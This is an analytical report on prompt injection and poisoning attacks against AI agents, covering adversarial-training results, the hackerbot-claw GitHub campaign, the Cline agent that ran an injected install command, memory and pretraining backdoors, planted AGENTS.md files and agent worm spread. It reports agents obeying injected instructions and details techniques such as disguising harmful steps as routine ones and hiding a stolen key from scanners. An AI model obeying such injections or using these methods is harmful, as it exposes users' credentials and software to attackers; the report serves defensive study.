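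OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest gain was against the kind of forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues also studied. Resistance to these attacks rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

That last figure is the least informative about new attackers, because the same program supplied the model's training data. In harder tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets, and all agentic coding, out of the adversarial training. GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. Ambiguous tasks and grading errors explain some of the shortfall, but the gap between 50% and 99.95% is too wide for them to explain all of it. The training generalises, but it protects less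 well against attacks that differ more from those in its training data.

GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in the competition scenarios, which neither model had trained on. As a rough check, Gray Swan's figure of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol at 15 attempts would be about 2% per attempt if all attempts were equally likely to work. The two results are of the same order of magnitude, though the attacks and scenarios differ.

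A model can also become harder to attack by doing less. OpenAI tested for this and found no loss of ordinary capabilities, but it had an interest in that result because it built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests.

GPT-Red's low success rates show that GPT-5.6 can resist its attacks, but a stronger successor to GPT-Red may succeed more often, as the stronger version of Shade did against Claude models. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

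### Does an attack on one model work on another?

Hofer and colleagues conclude that attacks optimised on small open models do not transfer to GPT-5. Their result concerns text developed on one model and used unchanged on another. It is consistent with the successes against GPT-5 and its relatives described above, which came from programs that developed their attacks on the target model or a very similar one.

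The study took gibberish strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tested them on seven other models, using 20 task pairs. The strings still worked between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results are narrow because all the strings came from a single small model, and the study didn't test the readable texts from the black-box search in the same way.

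Readable attack texts carry over to other models in some cases but not others. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. But the competition attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark had each worked on several models.

AutoInject's results are similarly uneven. Texts that it developed on GPT-5-nano succeeded 45% of the time on the older GPT-4o-mini when the malicious goal stayed fixed, but only 1.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second test with eight varied task pairs, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 56%. These numbers are uncertain with so few pairs, but the large difference suggests that the task matters as much as the model. AutoInject also beat RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), on most targets, even though RL-Hammer had trained on far more tasks to make its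 attacks transfer.

Much of this would make sense if attacks transfer more easily to weaker or closely related models than to stronger, unrelated ones. GPT-Red's attacks fit this pattern, succeeding up to nearly twice as often when OpenAI replayed them on earlier GPT-5 models. Some results don't fit. For example, GPT-4.1-nano was much easier to attack directly than GPT-5-nano, yet texts from GPT-5-nano succeeded on it only 8% of the time in the first AutoInject test.

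For an attacker, the safest plan is therefore to practise on the same model that the victim uses. This is easy when the developer sells access to it, but the queries pass through the developer's servers and may be noticed. With an open model, an attacker can practise in private for as long as the computing budget lasts. The target models in these transfer tests are also old. Hofer and colleagues leave open whether the barrier will remain as open models approach the abilities of closed ones, and a test that starts from a 4-billion-parameter model provides little evidence on that question.

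### Injections on the live web

Laboratory results show what an automated search can find, but not how often anyone uses one. Several organisations have looked for injections on public websites, and most of them have a commercial interest in the findings.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used its own monitoring data to find the first case it had seen of a page with text meant to get a scam past an AI system that reviews advertisements. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, Unit 42's report appeared on 3 March 2026 and documented 22 techniques for building such texts. That count shows how varied the techniques are, but not how many pages use them or how many agents obey the text. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against this kind of attack.

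Google can better estimate how common injections are because it can compare the pages that contain them with a very large total. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's data come from a crawl of 2 to 3 billion pages a month, covering static sites such as blogs, forums and comment sections. The data exclude social media, and a crawl of public pages cannot reach private email or shared documents, which make up much of what an agent with access to someone's accounts reads. Google sells both AI agents and security services, so it has commercial reasons to understate the threat as well as to overstate it.

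Forcepoint, which sells data-security software, describes ten confirmed cases in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. The attackers' aims included financial fraud, deleting data and stealing the keys that programs use to access online services. The company found the injections by searching for a few stock phrases that crude injections tend to contain. Such a search would probably miss most of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 in the AgentDojo study, because they looked like normal business documents. The ten cases prove that people are planting injections, but they can't be used to estimate the total number.

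In the academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also set out to measure how common injections are on web pages. They point out that site owners and ordinary contributors, as well as outside attackers, can plant instructions for AI systems. A raw count of pages with such instructions may therefore include some where the instructions are closer to a nuisance than an attack.

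Researchers can also rarely tell from a planted text whether a person or an optimiser wrote it, and a web crawl can't show whether an agent ever read the text and obeyed it. Logs of the agents' tool calls could show this, but they belong to the companies that run the agents.

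## How did an autonomous bot fare against code repositories that use AI agents?

Most logs of what AI agents read and do are private, but logs from public code repositories are often open to anyone. In late February and early March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public repositories on GitHub. It ran its own code in at least four of them by exploiting well-known flaws in their automation. It also tried to manipulate Claude-based agents at two projects, and they refused every time. Also in February, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised release of Cline, an AI coding tool. An attacker had stolen the token by manipulating an agent very similar to those hackerbot-claw targeted.

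### Pull requests and build pipelines

To open a pull request, an outsider copies a project's code repository, edits the copy and asks the maintainers to merge the edits. The project's build pipeline, which automatically tests, builds and publishes software when code changes, often starts work on the request before anyone reads it. GitHub runs each pipeline job on a temporary virtual machine. That machine may hold access tokens, cloud credentials and the keys for publishing the software, according to Microsoft's June 2026 analysis of AI agents in build pipelines.

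A job that tests an outsider's changes has to run the outsider's code. GitHub's ordinary setting for pull requests keeps the repository's secrets away from that job. Another setting gives the job the repository's own permissions, which is useful for chores such as labelling pull requests but dangerous if the job also fetches and runs the outsider's code.

A second flaw arises when a job pastes text that the outsider chose, such as a file name, into a command. The machine may then run part of that text as a separate command. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) quotes the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares this to the old trick of typing database commands into web forms. Attackers can exploit both flaws even if neither they nor the repository use an AI model.

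### The campaign

The fullest report is Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026). Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines. The bot's account was created on 20 February, and its profile described an index of known weaknesses, with 9 classes and 47 sub-patterns, that the bot used to scan repositories. According to BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418*, the attacks ran from 05:12 UTC on 27 February to 18:32 on 28 February, about 37 hours. Sharma dates one more attack to 2 March.

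The monitoring company Datadog was among the first targets. At 05:26:25 on 27 February, the bot opened a pull request with a command hidden in a file name. According to the timeline from Hamsen and colleagues, the pipeline ran the command 17 seconds later, and Datadog's detector raised an alert 16 seconds after that. The command failed, and at 05:44:30 the bot opened a second pull request with a revised version, which ran 15 seconds later and worked. Two minutes later, the bot pushed a harmless change to the repository.

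The 15 and 17 seconds mostly measure how quickly Datadog's pipeline started. A person with a prepared pull request could have set off the same job almost as fast. The attacker revised the command in the 18 minutes between the two attempts, which a person could also easily have done.

At awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language, the bot made six attempts over 18 hours. Sharma thinks the first four failed because of technical errors. *Hackerbot-Claw*, Cohen's (2026) analysis for the company Pillar Security, interprets them as probes to see which pipeline jobs would respond, since all four came within 30 minutes. After a gap of most of a day, the bot's fifth attempt ran code, and eleven minutes later its sixth sent the job's token to the attacker's server. The token allowed its holder to change the project's code but would have expired after about an hour. Cohen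 could not determine whether the attacker used it.

The other pipeline attacks followed the same two patterns. At akri, a cloud-computing project, anyone could start a job that ran a script from the pull request. At Microsoft and RustPython, a version of the Python programming language, the bot hid its command in the name of a branch, which is a separate line of changes within a repository.

### How many repositories did it breach?

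Sharma's post, which grew as the campaign went on, gives three totals: four, five and six out of seven repositories. They differ because of the doubtful cases.

| Target | Way in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy | Pipeline ran code from the pull request | Attacker took over the repository |
| awesome-go | Pipeline ran code from the pull request | Attacker stole a token with write access |
| akri | Pipeline ran code from the pull request | Attacker's code ran |
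| Datadog | Command in a file name | Attacker's code ran and pushed a harmless change |
| Microsoft | Command in a branch name | Attacker's code probably ran |
| RustPython | Command in a branch name | Command started but failed before doing anything |
| ambient-code | Prompt injection | Claude refused |

The first four are certain. Including Microsoft makes five, and including RustPython makes six. The evidence for Microsoft is a pause of 2 minutes 38 seconds in a step that should take milliseconds. InfoQ's count of five includes RustPython. Cohen confirmed only three, leaving out RustPython and treating Datadog as uncertain, but Datadog's own logs remove that doubt.

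Four out of seven is a poor estimate of the share of repositories that are vulnerable, because the bot scanned for weaknesses first and outsiders don't know how many projects it passed over. A less selective campaign followed in March and early April. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* describes an attacker who opened over 475 malicious pull requests in 26 hours, apparently with the help of a language model. Fewer than 10% of the attempts that Wiz analysed succeeded, mostly against small hobby projects. Several large projects stopped the attack with simple rules, such as requiring a maintainer's approval before the pipeline ran a newcomer's code. The attacker still compromised at least two published software packages.

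### The Trivy takeover

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a widely used tool that scans software for security flaws. At 03:28 on 28 February, Trivy's pipeline ran code from one of hackerbot-claw's pull requests, which exposed a token that worked across many of Aqua's repositories. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used this token to change Trivy's main page without a pull request.

But the attacker probably already had the token. BoostSecurity traced an earlier attack on the same pipeline job to a throwaway account, which opened a pull request at 00:18 on 27 February and closed it a minute later. The attacker's server last received data at 00:27, most likely including the token. In *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, Robert reproduces a timeline that a Trivy maintainer compiled from GitHub's audit logs. It shows unauthorised use of the token from 12:01 that day. The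 maintainers believe the same attacker ran both accounts.

If so, the attacker waited about eleven and a half hours before first using the token and had held it for more than a day by the time of the 19-minute episode. That episode is therefore weak evidence about how fast an attacking agent can exploit a new credential.

The attacker also used Aqua's credentials to publish two malicious versions of Trivy's extension for code editors, on 27 and 28 February. These tried to start five AI coding agents on a developer's machine, with permission checks turned off, and told them to collect credentials. Cohen found no public trace of data stolen by the second version.

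The worst damage began at 00:14 on 1 March, when a script started deleting years of Trivy releases. Thirteen minutes later, the attacker renamed the repository and put an empty one in its place. Build pipelines elsewhere that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working. Cohen writes that the whole takeover happened within 45 minutes on 28 February, but the audit log is better evidence.

Aqua Security restored the repository the same day, but it admits in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that it failed to replace all the exposed credentials on 1 March. On 19 March an attacker published a malicious version of Trivy itself and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on to code that stole credentials. Aqua contained this in about three hours but found the attacker back in its systems on 22 March.

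Aqua blames credentials that were still valid after the first clean-up, while BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) leaves open how the attacker got back in. The March malware carries the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP, but this does not show that the group also ran hackerbot-claw.

### Was the bot autonomous?

hackerbot-claw's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. Both claims rest on the bot's own description, and an attacker has reason to exaggerate.

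Cohen looked for independent evidence. The bot once pushed its changes 11 seconds after copying a repository, and it repeated its probes about every 59 seconds. Cohen argues that nobody types that fast. But a fixed script with prepared files could do the same, so the speed shows that the attacks were automated, but not that a language model was in charge. The variety of the attacks is a little more informative, because the method was tailored to each target's pipeline. A fixed script would not do that, though a skilled person could.

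There were also signs that a person was involved. Someone had manually started 10 of the 69 recorded runs of the profile's own automation, in four sessions at fairly regular hours. Shortly after the attack on Trivy, the profile began updating every five hours instead of every half hour, presumably to attract less attention. Cohen concludes that a human operator chose the targets and the strategy, while a language model wrote and submitted the attacks. If so, hackerbot-claw was less independent than its profile claimed, somewhere between a tool and an attacking agent.

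### The agents that refused

The bot attempted prompt injection four times. Two of the attempts were bug reports at Datadog, which uses Claude to sort incoming reports in another of its repositories. In them, the bot told Claude to ignore its instructions, and then to label every open report or to edit the file that lists who must review changes. The bot also asked for a short story about hackerbot-claw. Claude identified both reports as attacks and continued sorting.

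The other two attempts targeted ambient-code, a project where Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews pull requests. Claude loads the project's instruction file as trusted material. The bot replaced that file with orders to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a fake approval. Claude refused and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later, the bot tried again with the orders rewritten as a bland consistency policy. Claude refused again, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

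Four refusals are encouraging but prove little. If all four attempts had the same chance of success, four failures in a row would be plausible even if that chance were as high as about 50%. The injections were also crude, and three asked for plainly odd behaviour.

At ambient-code, the reviewer could read pull requests, list issues and post comments, but it had no tool for editing files or committing changes. These limits would have blocked the vandalism even if Claude had obeyed. They would not have blocked the fake approval, because posting comments was part of the reviewer's job, so only Claude's refusal prevented it. Sharma's summary calls Claude's detection the only defence that held, which understates the role of the tool limits.

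Datadog's report sorter had no access to important secrets and could not change code or open pull requests, so the refusals there probably prevented nothing worse than some mislabelled reports. In the repository that the bot breached, the attacker's code ran with write access without having to get past a model. The repository's rules limited the damage. Changes to the main branch required a pull request, which pipeline jobs could neither create nor approve, so the attacker ended up with only a side branch that nobody used. At Trivy, by contrast, the stolen token was enough to change the main branch directly.

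### The agent that obeyed

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers had added an agent to sort bug reports. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, any GitHub user could start the agent by filing a report, and it could run shell commands. The agent used the same Claude add-on for GitHub as Datadog and ambient-code.

The pipeline pasted each report's title directly into Claude's prompt. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, used a copy of the repository to test a title that looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a helper tool before continuing. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction in every test. An attacker could put any program in the supposed tool, and it would run before Claude could inspect it.

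This gave an attacker control of a machine with few permissions. But all the pipeline jobs in the repository shared a cache, a store of files that one job saves and another reuses. An attacker could plant altered files there and wait for the nightly release job, which held the tokens for publishing Cline, to load them.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and got no answer. Somebody else found the public copy Khan had used for testing. Michael Bargury uses public archives to reconstruct what followed in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). An unknown user copied Cline's repository on 28 January, filed a report with a malicious title 12 minutes later, and closed it after about five minutes. Khan later noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February.

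Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry through which it distributes its command-line program, so the exposed token still worked. Khan forwarded an anonymous warning about this the next day, but Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

On 17 February, someone used the token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. It stayed available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer machines may have been affected, since one machine can download a package more than once. The release added only OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, and left Cline's own program unchanged. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point, but whoever controlled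 the token could just as easily have published malware.

This attack was slow, with twenty days between the malicious report and the release, and a person could have carried out every attacker step in the public record by hand. The attack relied on Cline's own automation, which read a stranger's text and acted on it without anyone checking.

### Why the outcomes differed

A weaker model does not explain the result well. In Gray Swan's corrected benchmark, Opus 4.5 resisted injections about as well as its successor, Opus 4.6. The comparison is imperfect because Cline and ambient-code used different models, but Opus 4.5 was not unusually vulnerable to injections for a model in early 2026.

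The wording probably mattered more. Hackerbot-claw mostly asked Claude to abandon its task or do something visibly harmful. The title at Cline contained a request for a routine step that seemed to help with the task, and the harmful part was in a package that Claude never read. Hofer and colleagues found the same pattern in the injections that worked on GPT-5.

Microsoft's analysis supports this explanation. Its researchers set up a test pipeline with the same Claude add-on and used an injection to obtain the key that the pipeline used to pay for Claude. Anthropic had anticipated such attacks and removed credentials from the environment where Claude ran shell commands, but it had not isolated the file-reading tool in the same way. The researchers presented their request as a compliance review and had Claude disguise the key in its output. Neither Claude nor GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials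 recognised it. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it by 5 May.

This was a laboratory test, but Microsoft also saw injections in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one repository, an attacker disguised the instructions as an ordinary feature request, and the agent prepared a malicious change to a documentation site. That repository was a copy of the real project, and the attacker seems to have used the copy for practice.

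The result also casts some doubt on the tool limits at ambient-code. Its reviewer could read files and post comments, and Microsoft lists comments among the ways an attacker can get a key out. A more persuasive injection in February might have stolen the reviewer's key, even though it could not have changed any code.

Microsoft's researchers first gave a frontier model an hour to search for the flaw without the add-on's source code, and it found nothing useful. They found the flaw after supplying the code and directing the model themselves. Cohen infers a similar division of labour between human and AI for hackerbot-claw.

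Microsoft recommends that maintainers follow the "Rule of Two", which allows an agent in a pipeline at most two of these capabilities: reading untrusted text, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Cline's agent had all three. It read titles written by strangers, its machine held the key for its Claude account, and it could run any command and contact any server.

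The risk to the more valuable secrets, the publishing tokens, was harder to spot. They belonged to a different job, and the agent's GitHub token could only read the code and edit bug reports. But the two jobs shared a cache that didn't appear in either job's permissions, so a maintainer who checked only the agent's permissions would have missed the danger. Applying the rule properly means tracing everything an agent can write to and checking which other jobs will later load it.

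## What does automation do to poisoning, and can it spread from agent to agent?

Automation makes it easy to write poisoned material and plant it in many places, but the attacker still has to wait for the target to load it. In laboratories, researchers have made poisoned text and images that agents pass on to one another. Outside laboratories, the worms that have targeted AI tools were ordinary programs that spread through software packages.

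| Target | Time until the poison acts | What automation speeds up | What it cannot speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months | Writing the documents and posting them | The developer's data collection, training and release |
| Memory and document stores | Minutes to weeks | Planting entries, and the agent's own reading | The arrival of a task that needs the entry |
| Plug-ins, packages and instruction files | As soon as an agent loads them | Publishing many copies, and installing updates | The first installation, or a session in the right folder |

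### Training data

A developer first trains a language model on a vast collection of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. In October 2025, a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the text (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

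The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger does. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

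The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. But Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured a different kind of damage, the general loss of quality in poisoned models, and found that it grows with the poisoned fraction of the text.

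Most attackers have little use for a model that outputs gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or agent.

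A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour from pretraining through to the finished agent. They planted documents in the pretraining data that explained, in ordinary prose, that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. After pretraining, they trained each model on only clean data to be an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

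When 0.1% of the training text (about 500,000 documents) was poisoned, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string of characters. Hu and colleagues tested smaller doses only with the rare string, in single training runs, where the rate fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 1.4% with 2,500 documents.

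The smallest doses in the two studies contained about the same amount of text. One was 250 documents, or roughly 420,000 tokens, and the other was 2,500 shorter documents, or roughly 500,000 tokens. A dose of about this size reliably produced gibberish in a raw model but made a finished agent run the command on very few prompts. The clean post-training, the harder behaviour or the different style of document could each explain the drop, and neither study separates their effects.

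The file path is the more worrying trigger because paths containing a company's name already appear on that company's machines, whereas an attacker has to plant a rare string where the agent will read it. The backdoor is also hard to notice. Poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and on prompts without the trigger they issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

### Getting the documents into the training data

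Software can do most of the attacker's work. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write their documents by combining 10,000 technical topics with 50 styles, such as changelogs and forum answers. A person would need years to write a document for each of the 500,000 combinations.

Placing the documents is harder. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a web page would end up in training data. They inserted the comments into stored copies of pages, so nothing went onto live sites. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. When a page had one, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived its conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The chance for a randomly chosen page is therefore

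0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. But most of those pages have no comment section. An attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 successful comments, which a commenting program could easily post.

This estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would be a far smaller dose. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. If an attacker needed 500,000 documents, the largest dose Hu and colleagues used, the same calculation gives almost 13 million comments.

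Besides posting comments, attackers can poison some datasets that are lists of web addresses by buying addresses whose owners have let them lapse. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of one well-known image dataset this way would cost about $60. Advertisements don't work, according to Graf and colleagues, because the crawler doesn't keep their text.

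It is unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, success with the file path rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a planted preference for one company over its rival. After instruction tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The results may differ because ordinary post-training overwrites a general preference but leaves a backdoor intact, since it never shows the model the trigger. All these models are much smaller than frontier models, so neither trend necessarily holds for them.

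Poisoned pretraining text has no effect until a developer collects it, trains a model on it and releases the model, however fast the attacker writes and posts. The attacker can't test the result until then, whereas an optimiser working against a live agent gets quick feedback. The attacker may also never learn which documents entered the training data. Practising on small models helps only if the results carry over to the target model.

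### Memory and document stores

Memory poisoning can take effect at the next task. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, studied agents that save their past work and use it as examples for later users. The attacker had no direct access to the memory and could only ask questions like any other user.

One of the agents looked up medical records. The attacker worded questions to make the agent write into its own reasoning the false claim that one patient's data was now stored under another patient's number, and the agent saved this reasoning. When someone else later asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved the saved example, followed it and fetched the wrong records. Across agents for medical records, online shopping and exam questions, the false entries got into memory more than 95% of the time, and the attack changed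 later answers about 70% of the time.

These conditions favoured the attacker because the memories held few genuine entries to compete with the false ones. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical-records agent whose memory already contained legitimate entries and found it much less effective. The attack also requires a memory that several users share. If each user has a separate memory, an outsider has to insert the false entry another way, such as through an email that the agent summarises and saves.

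As with training data, the size of a document store gives little protection against poisoning. An agent retrieves only the few passages that best match a question, so planted documents need just to outrank the genuine ones on that question. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an older attack, PoisonedRAG, that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question.

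Automation lets an attacker plant poisoned entries for thousands of questions, and an agent that writes its own notes does some of the planting itself. An agent that runs every few minutes will also retrieve a poisoned entry sooner than one that waits for a person. But a false note about one patient does nothing until somebody asks about that patient. An attacker can shorten the wait by choosing a common topic, but common topics usually have more genuine entries to outrank and more people who might notice the error.

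### Skills, extensions and instruction files

Plug-ins and instruction files have the shortest delay because agents load them to act on them. OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, uses "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that users download from a marketplace called ClawHub. Koi Security (*ClawHavoc*, 2026) audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which it attributed to one campaign. Those 335 skills posed as useful tools and told users to install a supposed prerequisite that was really a password-stealing program.

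Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, and software can easily generate hundreds of similar listings, so a single campaign could fill more than a tenth of the marketplace. The audit doesn't show how many people installed the campaign's skills, and the user still had to choose a skill and follow its instructions.

In October 2026, an attacker avoided that obstacle by replacing a product people already trusted. The attacker targeted the extension marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker used a stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache from which the marketplace serves downloads. The original in Open VSX, the public registry that supplies the marketplace, was never altered, so checking it would have found nothing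 wrong.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, users were exposed to the altered extension from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time on 29 October, about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received it. The extension tried to open a lasting backdoor on each machine but failed on most because it lacked administrator rights. It still added the attacker's login key and sent details of the machine to the attacker's server. Cursor does not report that the attacker used AI or any unusual automation. The altered version spread through the marketplace's normal distribution system, so users who updated the extension during those hours could receive it without choosing anything new.

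An instruction file can do similar harm without containing any program. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents look for a file with this name in the folder where they start and treat its contents as instructions. This one resembled ordinary engineering notes and led an agent to try to install a known malicious package. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

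Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security suspects a website, because a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and choose the file's name. The company built a page that does this, but that doesn't prove it happened to the customer. The post's subtitle claims that attackers "are dropping" such files from the web, but the evidence is one file of unknown origin.

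The company also tested whether agents obey an instruction file planted in Downloads. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, obeyed in over 90% of tries and Claude Code in about half, according to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. These rates are much higher than those in the system cards, probably because an agent has good reason to trust an instruction file. Claude had refused a planted instruction file at ambient-code, but that file asked for plainly odd behaviour and the one in Downloads did not.

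Forever Security adds that about half of its customers run a coding agent in a Downloads folder. These customers are companies, so a single employee doing this may be enough for a company to count, and the share of agent sessions at risk could be much smaller. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The article also reports that since September, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md if its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md, is missing. One planted file can therefore work on agents made by several developers.

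### The reproduction number

In all these cases, the attacker or a distribution system has to deliver every copy. A worm is an attack in which each victim passes copies on to others. Whether it spreads depends on its reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists define as the average number of new victims that each victim infects. If a compromised agent contacts n others and each accepts the attack with probability p, then

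R = n × p

Suppose each agent has 20 contacts and 2% of them accept, so R is 0.4. A hundred compromised agents infect 40 more, those infect 16, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about 167 agents in total. If 10% accept, R is 2 and the number of new infections doubles each round. Starting from the same hundred agents, the tenth round alone adds about 100,000 infections, if enough uninfected agents remain.

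R is an average, so luck matters while the outbreak is small. If a single agent starts the second outbreak and its 20 contacts decide independently, there is a 12% chance that they all refuse. Including chains that die out later, the worm has about an 18% chance of failing.

The p in this formula is the probability that the receiving agent reads the message, obeys it, and sends on a copy that still works, which is harder to achieve than an ordinary successful injection. If the agent obeys half the time and produces a working copy in a fifth of those cases, p is 10%. In Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 followed about 0.1% of single injection attempts. Even if every successful injection produced a working copy, an agent would need more than 1,000 contacts to push R above 1.

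As with mass mailings, an average can hide one text that works on every agent running the same model. If each compromised agent contacts 20 others, and one text in fifty always works while the rest never do, R averages 0.4 across all the texts but is 20 for the one that works.

Automation shortens each round. Ten doublings take ten days if people read their mail once a day, but ten minutes if agents read it every minute. A worm with R below 1 still dies out, only sooner. But automation can also raise R, because an agent may write to everyone in an address book without hesitating as a person would.

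### Worms in the laboratory

In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Stav Cohen, Bitton and Nassi describe Morris II, a worm they built and named after the Morris worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. They tested it on email assistants they had built around three models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The first assistant saved a malicious email in its document store. When it later retrieved that email to help draft a reply, the text made it copy the malicious instructions into the reply, along with private data. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply and could spread the instructions in the same way.

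Because Morris II spreads through document stores, each round has to wait until an assistant retrieves the infected email, and that email must outrank others to be retrieved at all. The experiment showed that the cycle can work, but the researchers controlled every mailbox, and the models they tested are long out of date.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied spread at a much larger scale, simulating up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and kept the images they received. They used an optimiser to design an image that made an agent both misbehave and show the image to its next partner. Starting from a single infected agent, the image reached almost the whole population in 27 to 31 rounds of chat. It would have taken about 20 rounds if the number of infected agents had doubled every time.

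In their model, an infected agent has a chance β of passing the image on when it is the one asking the questions, which happens in half of its chats. It has a chance γ of recovering in each round, so it stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average. The reproduction number at the start is therefore

R = β / (2γ)

and the infection dies out if γ is at least half of β. A defence doesn't have to stop every transmission if agents recover quickly enough, for example by clearing their memories often.

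This simulation also favoured the attacker. Every agent ran the same small open model, so an image that worked on one would work on almost all. Random pairing kept bringing infected agents into contact with new ones, whereas real agents mostly deal with the same few people and services. The study shows how fast a highly contagious image could spread, but it doesn't estimate R for the agents people use today.

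### Worms in package registries

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of that developer's other packages. CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave followed in November, and Wiz counted more than 25,000 affected code repositories.

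Shai-Hulud had high acceptance from the start without having to persuade anyone, because developers and build pipelines routinely install new package versions, often without anyone reading the changes. Limited contacts constrained its spread, because the worm could continue only from machines that held a token for publishing packages.

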